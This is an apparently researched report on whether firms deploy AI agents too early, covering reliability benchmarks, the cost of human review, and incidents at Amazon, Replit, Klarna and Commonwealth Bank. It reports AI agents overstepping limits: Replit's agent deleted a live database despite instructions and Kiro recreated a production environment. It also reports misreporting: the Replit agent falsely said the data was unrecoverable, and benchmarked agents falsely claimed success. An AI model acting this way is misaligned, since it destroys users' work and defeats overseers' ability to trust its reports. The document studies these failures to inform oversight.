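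The British bank Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Anthropic's Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). That figure alone does not show whether Claude sorts the emails, drafts replies or sends them.

The table compares the four companies. A blank does not prove secrecy, because a company may have published the detail elsewhere.

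| Company | Task | Agents or cases | What the agent may do alone | Who reviews its work | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNY | Checking payments, among other tasks | About 140 digital employees across the bank | Identify problems with stuck payments | A human manager for each digital employee | |
| DBS | Corporate credit assessments | Used by about 1,500 employees | Write a draft | | |
| Stripe | Changes to software | More than 1,300 merged a week | Write and propose a change | People, before each change is merged | |
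| Barclays | Client emails | 120,000 a day | | | |

The volumes are impressive but hard to interpret without error rates. If Claude mishandled 1% of Barclays' emails, that would be 1,200 a day, and the errors could range from misfiled questions to missed fraud reports. Stripe's figure covers only the changes it merged. The agents would look far more reliable if reviewers rejected another 100 a week than if they rejected another 5,000.

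The limits are clearest at DBS and Stripe, where the agents prepare work for people. These rollouts are a poor test of whether companies let agents act alone too soon. A company may also find it easier to publicize an agent when it can say a person makes the final decision.

Companies often present agents to investors as good news. In December 2026, the Canadian bank BMO promoted its use of agents to service cards alongside a 10% rise in income (PYMNTS, *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%*, 2026). Companies naturally use earnings announcements to describe savings and growth, and are unlikely to include data on an agent's mistakes.

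### Which AI risks large companies acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group MIT FutureTech, checked whether 200 of the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge risks from AI. They took the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. To estimate results for the largest 1,000, they gave each randomly drawn company nine times the weight of a company in the top 100.

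They gathered every company's annual report, searched company websites, and used AI agents to look for anything they had missed. They also emailed the companies to invite corrections, and 16 of the 173 that received the email responded. A keyword search of the resulting 539 documents found 7,085 passages that might concern AI or its risks. They then used a language model, GPT-5.2, to classify whether each passage acknowledged any of 24 risks. A passage counted if the company recognized that a risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. People then checked the classifications for every company and every risk. In a test on 500 passages, the model's labels for whether a risk was present agreed with human coders' labels at least as well as the coders' labels agreed with one another.

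Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, compared with an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000, plus or minus eight points. The table shows the two most commonly acknowledged risks and four that relate more closely to agents.

| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| AI that performs unreliably | 18% | 3.6% |
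| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Failures when several AI agents interact | 1% | 0.1% |
| Racing to develop and deploy AI | 0% | 0.9% |

More than four in five of the largest companies did not acknowledge that AI may perform unreliably, although that is the most obvious risk of a claims agent. Racing was almost absent from the disclosures. The 0.9% represents one company from the random draw, in which each company counted nine times.

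Racing is defined as AI developers and states competing so hard that they may release unsafe systems, so an insurer might reasonably think the term does not apply to it. But none of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies, such as Alphabet and Meta, acknowledged racing either. They may still be racing but have a reason not to disclose it, since admitting that they rushed out unsafe products to beat rivals would help anyone who later sued them.

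Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier study of American annual filings in which companies that disclosed AI risks wrote mainly about legal and competitive concerns. But losing customers to a rival is a different risk from harming customers in the rush to keep up, and shareholders have more reason to ask about losing them.

Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risk and 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging any risk. Companies rarely linked a measure to a particular risk. An insurer that promises "human oversight" could mean that an adjuster reads every refusal or that a committee meets twice a year.

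The researchers gathered most of the study's documents in January and February 2026. Two-thirds of the documents dated from 2025, so many of them predate the companies' current agents. The search may also have missed some documents. Acknowledging a risk takes only a sentence, so a company that acknowledged all 24 risks might still manage them badly.

### What experts fear

The near absence of racing seems odd given the results of the companion survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts judged the same 24 risks over three anonymous rounds, reading one another's reasons and revising their answers. They gave racing an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest.

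They also estimated a 16.6% chance that racing would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments took no further precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical, affordable precautions, the estimate fell to between 5% and 10%. Across all the risks compared, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it.

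These estimates are opinions about events that have not happened, and people who study AI risks may be more worried than others. The experts were also considering national and global harm, and an insurer could wrongly refuse thousands of claims without coming close to the survey's definition of a catastrophe. The survey supports the claim that companies' disclosures leave out risks experts take seriously, but it is weak evidence that a particular insurer deployed its agent too early.

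### Anthropic's public offering

The sample of 200 omits Anthropic and OpenAI because neither had publicly traded shares in December 2025. Anthropic has since raised $107.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to PYMNTS. A company selling stock to the American public must describe its main risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the document misleads them. That makes a prospectus more credible than a voluntary web page about responsible AI.

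A supplier's prospectus is a poor guide to how its customers use agents. Companies list many risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning that agents may fail does not show how often they do. Anthropic can warn investors that a customer's agent might harm people and damage Anthropic's reputation, but if that customer is an insurer, only the insurer knows how large a payment the agent can make and whether an adjuster checks it. Anthropic also says that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use Claude, which shows how widely it has sold its models but not which decisions the banks have handed to agents.

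Anthropic was founded as a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This legal form allows them to make decisions such as the training delay in November, but it does not specify how much profit they should give up for safety. It also places no duty on an insurer that builds a claims agent with Claude.

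### Why silence does not prove that oversight is missing

A careful insurer has good reasons to say little about its agents. If it announced that an agent pays claims of up to $1,000 without approval, fraudsters would submit claims just under that limit. It might also want to keep a good testing method from rivals, or be discussing the agent confidentially with a regulator. If the company has billions in revenue, an agent in one department may be too small to matter to shareholders. Disclosure can also bring criticism with little benefit, because a company that reports a 2% error rate may look worse than a competitor that reports nothing.

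A company may also disclose nothing about its agents because it lacks the information. Hsu and colleagues report that many financial institutions struggle to say consistently which agents they have in production, what those agents are allowed to do and how they are contained. For example, a bank may have carefully approved one agent while employees in another department recently changed theirs.

No common standard resolves this. In April 2026, American bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on managing model risk, leaving banks to rely on their broader risk management. Saeri and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell a company that manages AI risks well but says nothing from one that does not manage them at all.

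A company's statement that it has controls is also weak evidence, because a company that exaggerates its use of AI can exaggerate its controls too, and even real controls may work badly.

### Disclosures that would show whether an agent is ready

Hsu and colleagues propose that a company publish a profile of each agent it deploys, stating how much the agent does without a person, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls limit it. The profile would show whether the company had only asserted these claims, tested them itself, or had an independent assessor test them. It would also list the changes that would make the claims invalid, such as a new underlying model or access to another tool.

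A profile of the claims agent might state that the agent handles burst-pipe claims on home policies, pays small claims without human help, and can recommend refusals but not send them. The profile would also name the software that blocks larger payments, and it would expire after a month or when the supplier replaced the model. If the agent then refused a storm claim without an adjuster's approval, the insurer could not easily argue that the agent was designed to do so.

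The proposal is a draft and does not yet include evidence that companies will produce such profiles at a reasonable cost. Several of its authors work at MLCommons, which develops AI tests and has an interest in companies using them. A description of limits would also not be enough without results. The table lists disclosures that would help an outsider judge the claims agent, including measures of reviewers' behavior that Hsu and colleagues suggest.

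| Disclosure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Share of payments and refusals the agent makes without approval | How much authority it has |
| Errors in a random sample of its decisions, beside adjusters' errors on similar claims | Whether it is better than the people it replaces |
| Time reviewers spend on each file, and how often they change or reject a decision | Whether review is more than a formality |
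| Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch | Whether reviewers would notice a real one |
| Refusals overturned on appeal, grouped by the month of the refusal | Whether slow-moving harm is building up |
| Dates of the tests, the promised launch and the actual launch | Whether a deadline came before evidence of readiness |

An insurer could make most of these figures look better by choosing easy claims, so an independent assessor should draw the sample. The insurer could disclose the payment limit privately to a regulator and publish the error rates and the number of successful appeals.

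Disclosure might also improve companies' behavior. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them. In Stein's model, managers neglect investments that shareholders cannot see, so they should have less to gain from skipping testing if shareholders can see its quality.

Only the last row of the table relates to financial pressure. Even if a company launched an agent on the promised date despite a failing score, proving that financial pressure was the reason would require the company's internal records.

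## Whether agents and their oversight are good enough for core processes

Researchers can test agents without waiting for companies to publish error rates. Their tests give a fair idea of what current agents can do unattended and how much checking they need, but cannot establish whether a particular insurer deployed an agent too early.

### Why average success is a poor guide

Suppose two claims agents each decide 90% of claims correctly. One is wrong on every storm claim but no others, so the insurer can send storm claims to adjusters. The other makes mistakes on all kinds of claims and may decide the same claim differently from one day to the next, so the insurer would have to check every claim to remove its mistakes. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference, and it also counts a misspelled name the same as wrongly refusing a family's claim for major home repairs.

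In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on the way engineers judge aircraft, reactors and cars. They divided reliability into four dimensions and measured them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it would mean for a claims agent | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It decides the same claim the same way each time | Variation in outcomes, in the types and order of actions, and in cost |
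| Robustness | It copes when a database times out, a date format changes or a customer words the claim differently | Accuracy under each kind of change, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Its confidence is a good guide to whether it is right | Calibration, discrimination and a score that combines them |
| Safety | It rarely breaks a rule, and does little harm when it does | Share of tasks without a violation, and severity of violations |

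The researchers ran each task five times. They scored the consistency of its outcomes as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the insurer at least knows what to expect.

Researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 research tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the research tasks.

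Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, lists accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges make reliability seem to lag further behind accuracy than it does, because even a poor agent starts with a high reliability score. Most models handle technical faults well, and a model that always fails counts as consistent. One agent with 27.6% accuracy scored 0.76 for reliability, the same as another with 46.7% accuracy. An insurer should therefore not base a launch decision on the overall score, but some of its components are useful.

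Discrimination matters most for oversight. It is the chance that an agent expresses more confidence in a task it got right than in one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate one scored only 0.54. If the insurer relied on such an agent to decide which claims an adjuster should see, many of the wrong decisions would never reach an adjuster. The researchers measured confidence by asking each agent for a number after it finished, and a company might get better warnings from a separate system.

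The airline results also matter for insurance because the agents moved money. Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. But 26 tasks is a small sample, and suppliers have since released stronger models.

### Newer agents

Several tests from the second half of 2026 also repeat tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes 507 business tasks that each agent attempted 20 times. *CoworkerBench* (2026) covers everyday office work among simulated colleagues, with three attempts at 94 of its tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model attempted each of 87 tasks five times.

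| Test | Agent | Succeeded on a single run | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | – | 46.9% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Kimi-K3 | – | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| *CoworkerBench* | GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | Claude Sonnet | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% |

GPT-6 Astra's 58.3% success rate is more encouraging than it looks because its failures are concentrated in particular kinds of work, which a company could identify and keep for people. It passed 47% of tasks 20 times in a row. If its chance of success were 58.3% on every task, it would do that on a given task only about once in 50,000 tries. Kimi-K3 would be much harder to supervise because it solved nearly every task at least once but few of them every time, so a successful demonstration would be very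 weak evidence that it is reliable.

Inconsistent agents can also do harm, as well as leave work unfinished. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 32 of the 94 repeated tasks in *CoworkerBench* on some runs but not others. In half of those 32 tasks, at least one failing run included an action the task prohibited. In one case, the agent made an advertiser an unapproved offer.

The agent with the best average may not be the most dependable. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of difficult programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. But Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, while Opus did so for only nine. An insurer that decides each claim once might therefore prefer Astra, even though a programmer who can try several times and keep the best result would prefer Opus.

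Agents are improving quickly. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tested them on business tasks that span several applications and require following company policies, giving credit only when an agent completed the whole task. In April, the best agent scored 9.9%. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In the April test, the three leading models wrongly declared success in 72% to 91% of their failures, often after processing only part of a list. A company that relies on agents' own reports to count completed tasks would miss these failures.

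### What freelance projects reveal about routine work

The Remote Labor Index shows a similar jump. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often an agent's work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for the previous version of Fable.

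A freelance project is usually a one-off with its own brief, and the agent has to deliver a finished product. Burst-pipe claims are narrower and follow written rules, so an agent that fails most freelance projects might still handle them well. But a claims agent may pay a claim before anyone checks the decision, whereas a freelancer's client can inspect the work before using it. The index also doesn't measure whether an agent would succeed if it did the same project again.

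How fast agents improve may matter more to the insurer than their current score. If a new version can more than double the previous version's score, a test from the spring may badly underrate the agent available in the autumn. That strengthens the case for running a pilot now and granting authority later, but it also gives an impatient executive a plausible reason to launch before repeating the test.

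### How small error rates add up

Settling a claim might take an agent 20 steps, from opening the invoice to instructing the payment system. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all 20 succeed with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

To get 99.5% of claims right, the agent could make only about one error in 4,000 steps. Real agents can do better than this calculation implies because they sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes. Companies also keep the chains of steps short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

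Suppose a large insurer receives 10,000 claims a day and its agent decides 99.5% of them correctly, which leaves 50 wrong. If reviewers check every decision and catch 80% of the errors, ten still get through each day, or 2,500 over 250 working days. At three minutes a claim, the review takes 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 63 people.

The insurer also has to check whether the agent is that accurate. If it tests 200 representative claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 150 wrong decisions a day. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, it needs about 600 claims in a row without an error.

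### How review eats the savings

The table adds more invented numbers. Adjusters working alone take 15 minutes a claim at $50 an hour and get 1% wrong. The agent costs $1 a claim. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each file, opening the photographs and the policy, catches 95% of errors instead of 80%.

| Arrangement | Staff hours a day | Cost a day | Wrong decisions a day that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
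| Adjusters alone | 2,500 | $125,000 | 100 |
| Agent with 12-minute review | 2,000 | $110,000 | 2.5 |
| Agent with 3-minute review | 500 | $35,000 | 10 |
| Agent with no review | 0 | $10,000 | 50 |

Without review, the agent saves $115,000 a day. Thorough review costs $100,000 a day, which leaves $15,000, so an insurer that had promised its board large savings could not deliver them if it checked every file properly.

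Quick review is better value. It costs $25,000 and catches 40 errors, or $625 per error, which is cheap if a typical error is paying $4,000 on a $400 invoice. Extending the review to 12 minutes costs $10,000 for each additional error caught. That is too much for most overpayments but may be worth paying to prevent a wrongful refusal, so the insurer should use the quick review for payments and the 12-minute review for refusals.

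A head of claims who has to show a return could save more than $6 million a year by dropping the quick review. The saving would appear in the next quarter's accounts, but many of the 40 extra errors a day would take months to surface. Nobody would have to approve a launch, because the agent is already in use. Financial pressure could therefore cause a premature deployment long after a careful launch, when the company removes the reviewers. In Stein's terms, review is easy to borrow from because shareholders can see its cost but not the errors it prevents.

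The claim that companies put agents into core processes too early is a prediction, and there is little evidence on how often they do it. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 138 conference talks by people who build agents, recorded between September 2024 and September 2025. Senior leaders often encouraged teams to rebuild products around agents. But when early deployments proved unstable, teams increasingly started with simple tasks, tested more and gave agents more autonomy in stages. Conference speakers may be more careful than most people who build agents, or may only describe themselves that way.

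The insurer could reasonably review fewer claims if it knew which ones to check. If it picks 1,000 of the 10,000 at random, it will review about five of the 50 errors and catch about four. A random sample helps estimate the error rate but stops few individual mistakes. To catch more errors with the same effort, the insurer needs a reliable way to tell which decisions are likely to be wrong, and the low discrimination scores suggest that agents' own confidence does not provide one.

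### What reviewers catch

The 80% catch rate may be optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. More time would help a reviewer who has not looked closely, but probably not one who misreads the evidence.

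High volume makes reviewing harder. At three minutes a file, a reviewer handles 160 claims in an eight-hour day and sees, on average, less than one error. This can lead to what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation", in which reviewers come to trust the agent, tire of repeated requests, approve them by reflex and may eventually lose the skill to judge the work. This can happen well before a serious error gets through.

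*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by checking only the finished work, and must supervise agents while they act. For example, an insurance adjuster who reads only a neat summary of a claim would not notice that the agent had opened last year's policy instead of the current one.

An insurer could have a second AI system check every claim. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model on AI-written drafts with planted errors, limiting how many facts it could look up. The model caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Its instructions assumed that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. On those assumptions, checking every line with nine lookups saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

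The experiment's cost calculation applies to any company, though the experiment is not evidence about human reviewers. As an agent improves, a company that minimizes its costs will check the agent's work less. This is the right choice if the company counts the full cost of missed errors, but an insurer that counts its own losses and not its customers' will cut review too soon.

A company's own records may not show whether its reviewers are keeping up. Suppose a software company orders its developers to double their output with AI, and the share of code changes it later reverses stays the same. Quality would seem unchanged, even though twice as many changes were being reversed and the figure left out any fault that went unnoticed or was never undone. Software is also unusually easy to test and restore, so even a good record there would reveal little about refused claims.

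Most evidence on human review comes from controlled studies of artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). An insurer that wants to know how well its own adjusters review agents' work will therefore have to test them. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development, likewise treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation.

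### Standards for adequate oversight

The reliability profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose for financial companies set out five tiers of autonomy. The table applies them to claims.

| Tier | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests only | Summarizes a claim |
| T1 | Performs single actions that a person requests | Drafts one letter |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving each important action | Prepares a payment for an adjuster to approve |
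| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when set conditions arise | Pays routine claims and passes on storm damage |
| T4 | Acts without approval inside limits that software enforces | Immediately pays any simple claim under $1,000 |

An insurer's oversight has to match the tier it claims. It could not claim T2 if its approval logs showed that adjusters accepted everything by reflex. If an agent failed a minimum safety requirement, the insurer could not issue a profile for it, however high its average score. At T3, Hsu and colleagues say the risk lies in the handoff to a person. Agents are poor at recognizing their own errors, so the insurer should rely more on fixed conditions for the handoff, such as any mention of a storm, than on the agent to flag its own uncertainty. For small payments, a T4 agent with a firm limit could be safer than a T3 agent with a loose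 one.

The profiles would be voluntary. American bank supervisors have no equivalent test, because their guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, does not cover agents. That guidance would not bind our insurer anyway, because insurers in the United States answer mainly to state regulators.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that use AI systems it classes as high-risk to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the systems, and to keep their logs for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The high-risk list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not home insurance claims, so our insurer's agent would probably be exempt from these duties even in Europe. The Act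 also sets no maximum error rate or minimum review time, so a company under pressure has considerable freedom to decide how much review is enough.

### Which tasks agents are ready for

A sensible standard is that the agent and its checks together should cause no more serious harm than the staff they replace, and still be worth their cost. Agents probably meet this standard already for simple work with explicit instructions. Shepard and Salimans found that even a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 97% of such tasks in April. At that rate, an agent would still get 300 of every 10,000 claims wrong, but ordinary software can catch many of the simplest errors, for example by blocking any payment larger than the invoice.

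Agents with low benchmark scores may still be ready for other work. Shepard and Salimans added misleading records and conflicting rules to make their tasks harder, so an insurer's ordinary claims may be easier. The judgments in the table are therefore starting points for the insurer's own tests.

| Task | Ready in late 2026? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing claims and drafting letters for adjusters | Yes | An adjuster still makes the decision |
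| Changing software, with automated tests and human review | Often | Engineers can test a change and undo it |
| Paying small, simple claims within a fixed limit | Yes, if the insurer's own tests show errors no worse than adjusters' | The rules are explicit and the insurer can absorb a mistake |
| Settling complicated claims across several systems without review | No | The best agents still fail almost half of the tasks in AutomationBench |
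| Sending refusals without an adjuster's approval | No | Agents seldom flag their own errors, and the harm is slow to appear and hard to undo |

An adjuster's approval makes refusals safer only if the adjuster has time to open the file. If the insurer refuses 1,000 of its 10,000 daily claims, a 12-minute review of each refusal takes 200 hours a day, the work of 25 full-time adjusters. At $50 an hour, that costs $10,000 a day, less than a tenth of what the agent saves.

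## Agent failures and reversals, and what caused them

Agents can often change software safely if engineers test and review the changes. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, let an agent work on a live system without that review, and a service that customers use went down for 13 hours.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that AWS had launched that July. Kiro made the changes by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on, according to The Decoder's summary of what four people told the Financial Times. Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, who had more access than intended, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. Amazon called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", according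 to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

Amazon said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud bills, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It said that no customer had asked about the outage and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

The permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but they don't explain why it did. An engineer with the same access might have tried a less drastic repair first. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two production outages after engineers let an agent resolve a problem unattended, and called them foreseeable. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false", but according to GeekWire, the newspaper reported that Amazon had acknowledged a second incident. Both statements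 could be true if the second incident did not affect AWS services.

Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems. Such a review takes little effort, and Kiro was already supposed to need approval, so Amazon probably gave it this much authority too soon. But the harm was too small to have justified a long delay.

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to the Miami Herald, and one employee described "so much pressure" to use the tools, Roytburg reported. No published record shows why Amazon set this target. It may have done so because shareholders want a return on its data centers. But Amazon also sells Kiro and wants customers to see its own engineers relying on it. The company may also have believed that AI made them faster.

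Amazon closed its leaderboard of AI use on May 29, 2026, and now measures "normalized deployments", meaning AI-assisted code that ships. Employees will find that number harder to inflate with trivial tasks, but it rewards them for shipping code, which is the step that can harm customers.

### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

Three months after the Kiro outage, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On March 5, the site failed for about six hours and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, according to internal documents that Business Insider reported on and NDTV summarized.

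The documents partly attributed the first outage to Amazon's AI assistant, Q. Amazon acknowledges a role for AI in only one incident, presumably this one. It says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. So even an agent that can only read and suggest can contribute to an outage if nobody checks where its advice comes from.

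The much larger outage on March 5 came from a change that someone deployed without going through Amazon's formal documentation and approval process. If Amazon's account is right, the outage linked to AI caused only about 2% of the order losses on the two days.

Other internal documents suggest that AI played a larger part. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cited a Financial Times report about a document prepared for Amazon's weekly retail technology meeting. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon may have removed it because it was embarrassing or because it was a wrong guess. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the systems behind the site, also wrote that the company had not fully established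 safeguards for generative AI. His statement is better evidence of premature use than the deleted reference, because Amazon was already urging engineers to adopt the tools.

Amazon responded with a 90-day safety reset covering about 335 of its most important systems. Engineers had to document each change and have two people review it. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that junior and mid-level engineers would also need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

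The same newspaper also raised job cuts as a possible cause, which Amazon disputes. The company had laid off roughly 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Fewer engineers may have been reviewing more code, in which case both AI and the layoffs would have contributed. Jassy, the chief executive, had told staff in June 2025 that Amazon would need fewer people because of AI, but he told investors in October that the cuts were about culture. It is unclear whether Amazon cut these jobs because it expected AI to reduce its need for staff.

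A failed deployment of Claude for coding also went unnoticed at Amazon for nearly five months and cost the company $1.8 million, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*. The sum is trivial for Amazon, whose capital expenditure in 2026 exceeds it every five minutes. But the loss appeared on Amazon's own bills. An insurer could take much longer to notice wrongly refused claims, because they appear in its accounts as savings.

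### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people create software by describing it. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. It deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data.

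The agent could run commands on the live database, and the only safeguard against it deleting the data was Lemkin's written instructions. He had already complained publicly that it invented data and gave false reports about its work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

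Software engineers routinely keep test and live databases apart. Replit had not taken this precaution before giving customers an agent that could delete data, so there is a strong case that it released the product too early. Lemkin was running an experiment and recovered his records, but another customer might have lost a working business's data. Replit was growing quickly in a crowded market and had investors who wanted growth, so competition and investor pressure are both plausible causes. No public record shows that either determined the release date.

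### Klarna's return to human customer service

In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna launched a customer service assistant built with OpenAI's technology. According to Gizmodo, Klarna announced that the assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service conversations in its first month and was doing the work of 700 people. Klarna also stopped hiring for more than a year, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

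In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting freelance customer service staff. The reversal was partial. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, apart from these freelancers, Klarna would still not replace employees who left. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski later clarified that the company was not abandoning AI in customer service.

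The harm is difficult to measure. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* describes customers frustrated by the assistant's limits, but Klarna did not publish an error rate. Its launch announcement claimed that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff. Satisfaction scores can miss customers with unusual problems who give up before anyone asks for a rating. An average across all conversations would also hide poor service in the small share of cases where mistakes harm a customer most.

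Financial pressure is a more plausible cause at Klarna than in the other cases. Klarna's valuation had fallen from $45.6 billion to as low as $6.7 billion, and the company was preparing to sell stock to the public, which it did in September 2025. In Stein's model, an approaching stock sale makes managers more short-sighted.

But Siemiatkowski blamed cost, which matters to any owner, and did not say that investors had set a deadline. He also seems to have believed in the technology. In 2023, he said he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", and in February 2025 he said AI could already do every human job. An optimist under financial pressure is likely to deploy early for both reasons, and Klarna's public statements do not show how much each one mattered.

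### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot to answer calls. It identified what each customer wanted and passed the call to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July, the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 that it planned to replace with the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

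Commonwealth Bank said its AI chatbot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Employees told their union that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, because the bank would not be open about call volumes.

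Even the bank's own figure looks too small to justify the cuts. The 2,000 calls a week come to about nine a day for each of the 45 employees. Nine calls would fill a seven-and-a-half-hour day only if each took 50 minutes. With shorter calls, the bot would also have to save a lot of time on the calls that still reached people.

The bank dropped the cuts in August after a three-week review. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and apologized to the employees. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, managers conceded they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months. According to Rose's *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI*, the chairman told shareholders at the annual meeting that October that the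 bank had made a mistake. Kathryn Sullivan, one of the 45, had spent years teaching another of the bank's chatbots to answer customers. She said some of the jobs the bank offered back were different from the old ones.

Commonwealth Bank's mistake was to cut staff before it knew how much work would remain. Nothing in these accounts shows that the bot malfunctioned. The bank had just reported a record profit of A$10.1 billion, so unlike Klarna, it was not under obvious financial strain. Its chief executive had said that profit could have been higher if the bank had made better use of AI. That shows the bank wanted returns from AI, but not that shareholders asked for these job cuts.

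### Answers to the four questions

The table applies the four questions for blaming financial pressure to the five main cases.

| Case | Did the agent cause the failure? | Was there a standard or a warning? | Did the company lack a standard, or override one? | Do records tie this to demands for returns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
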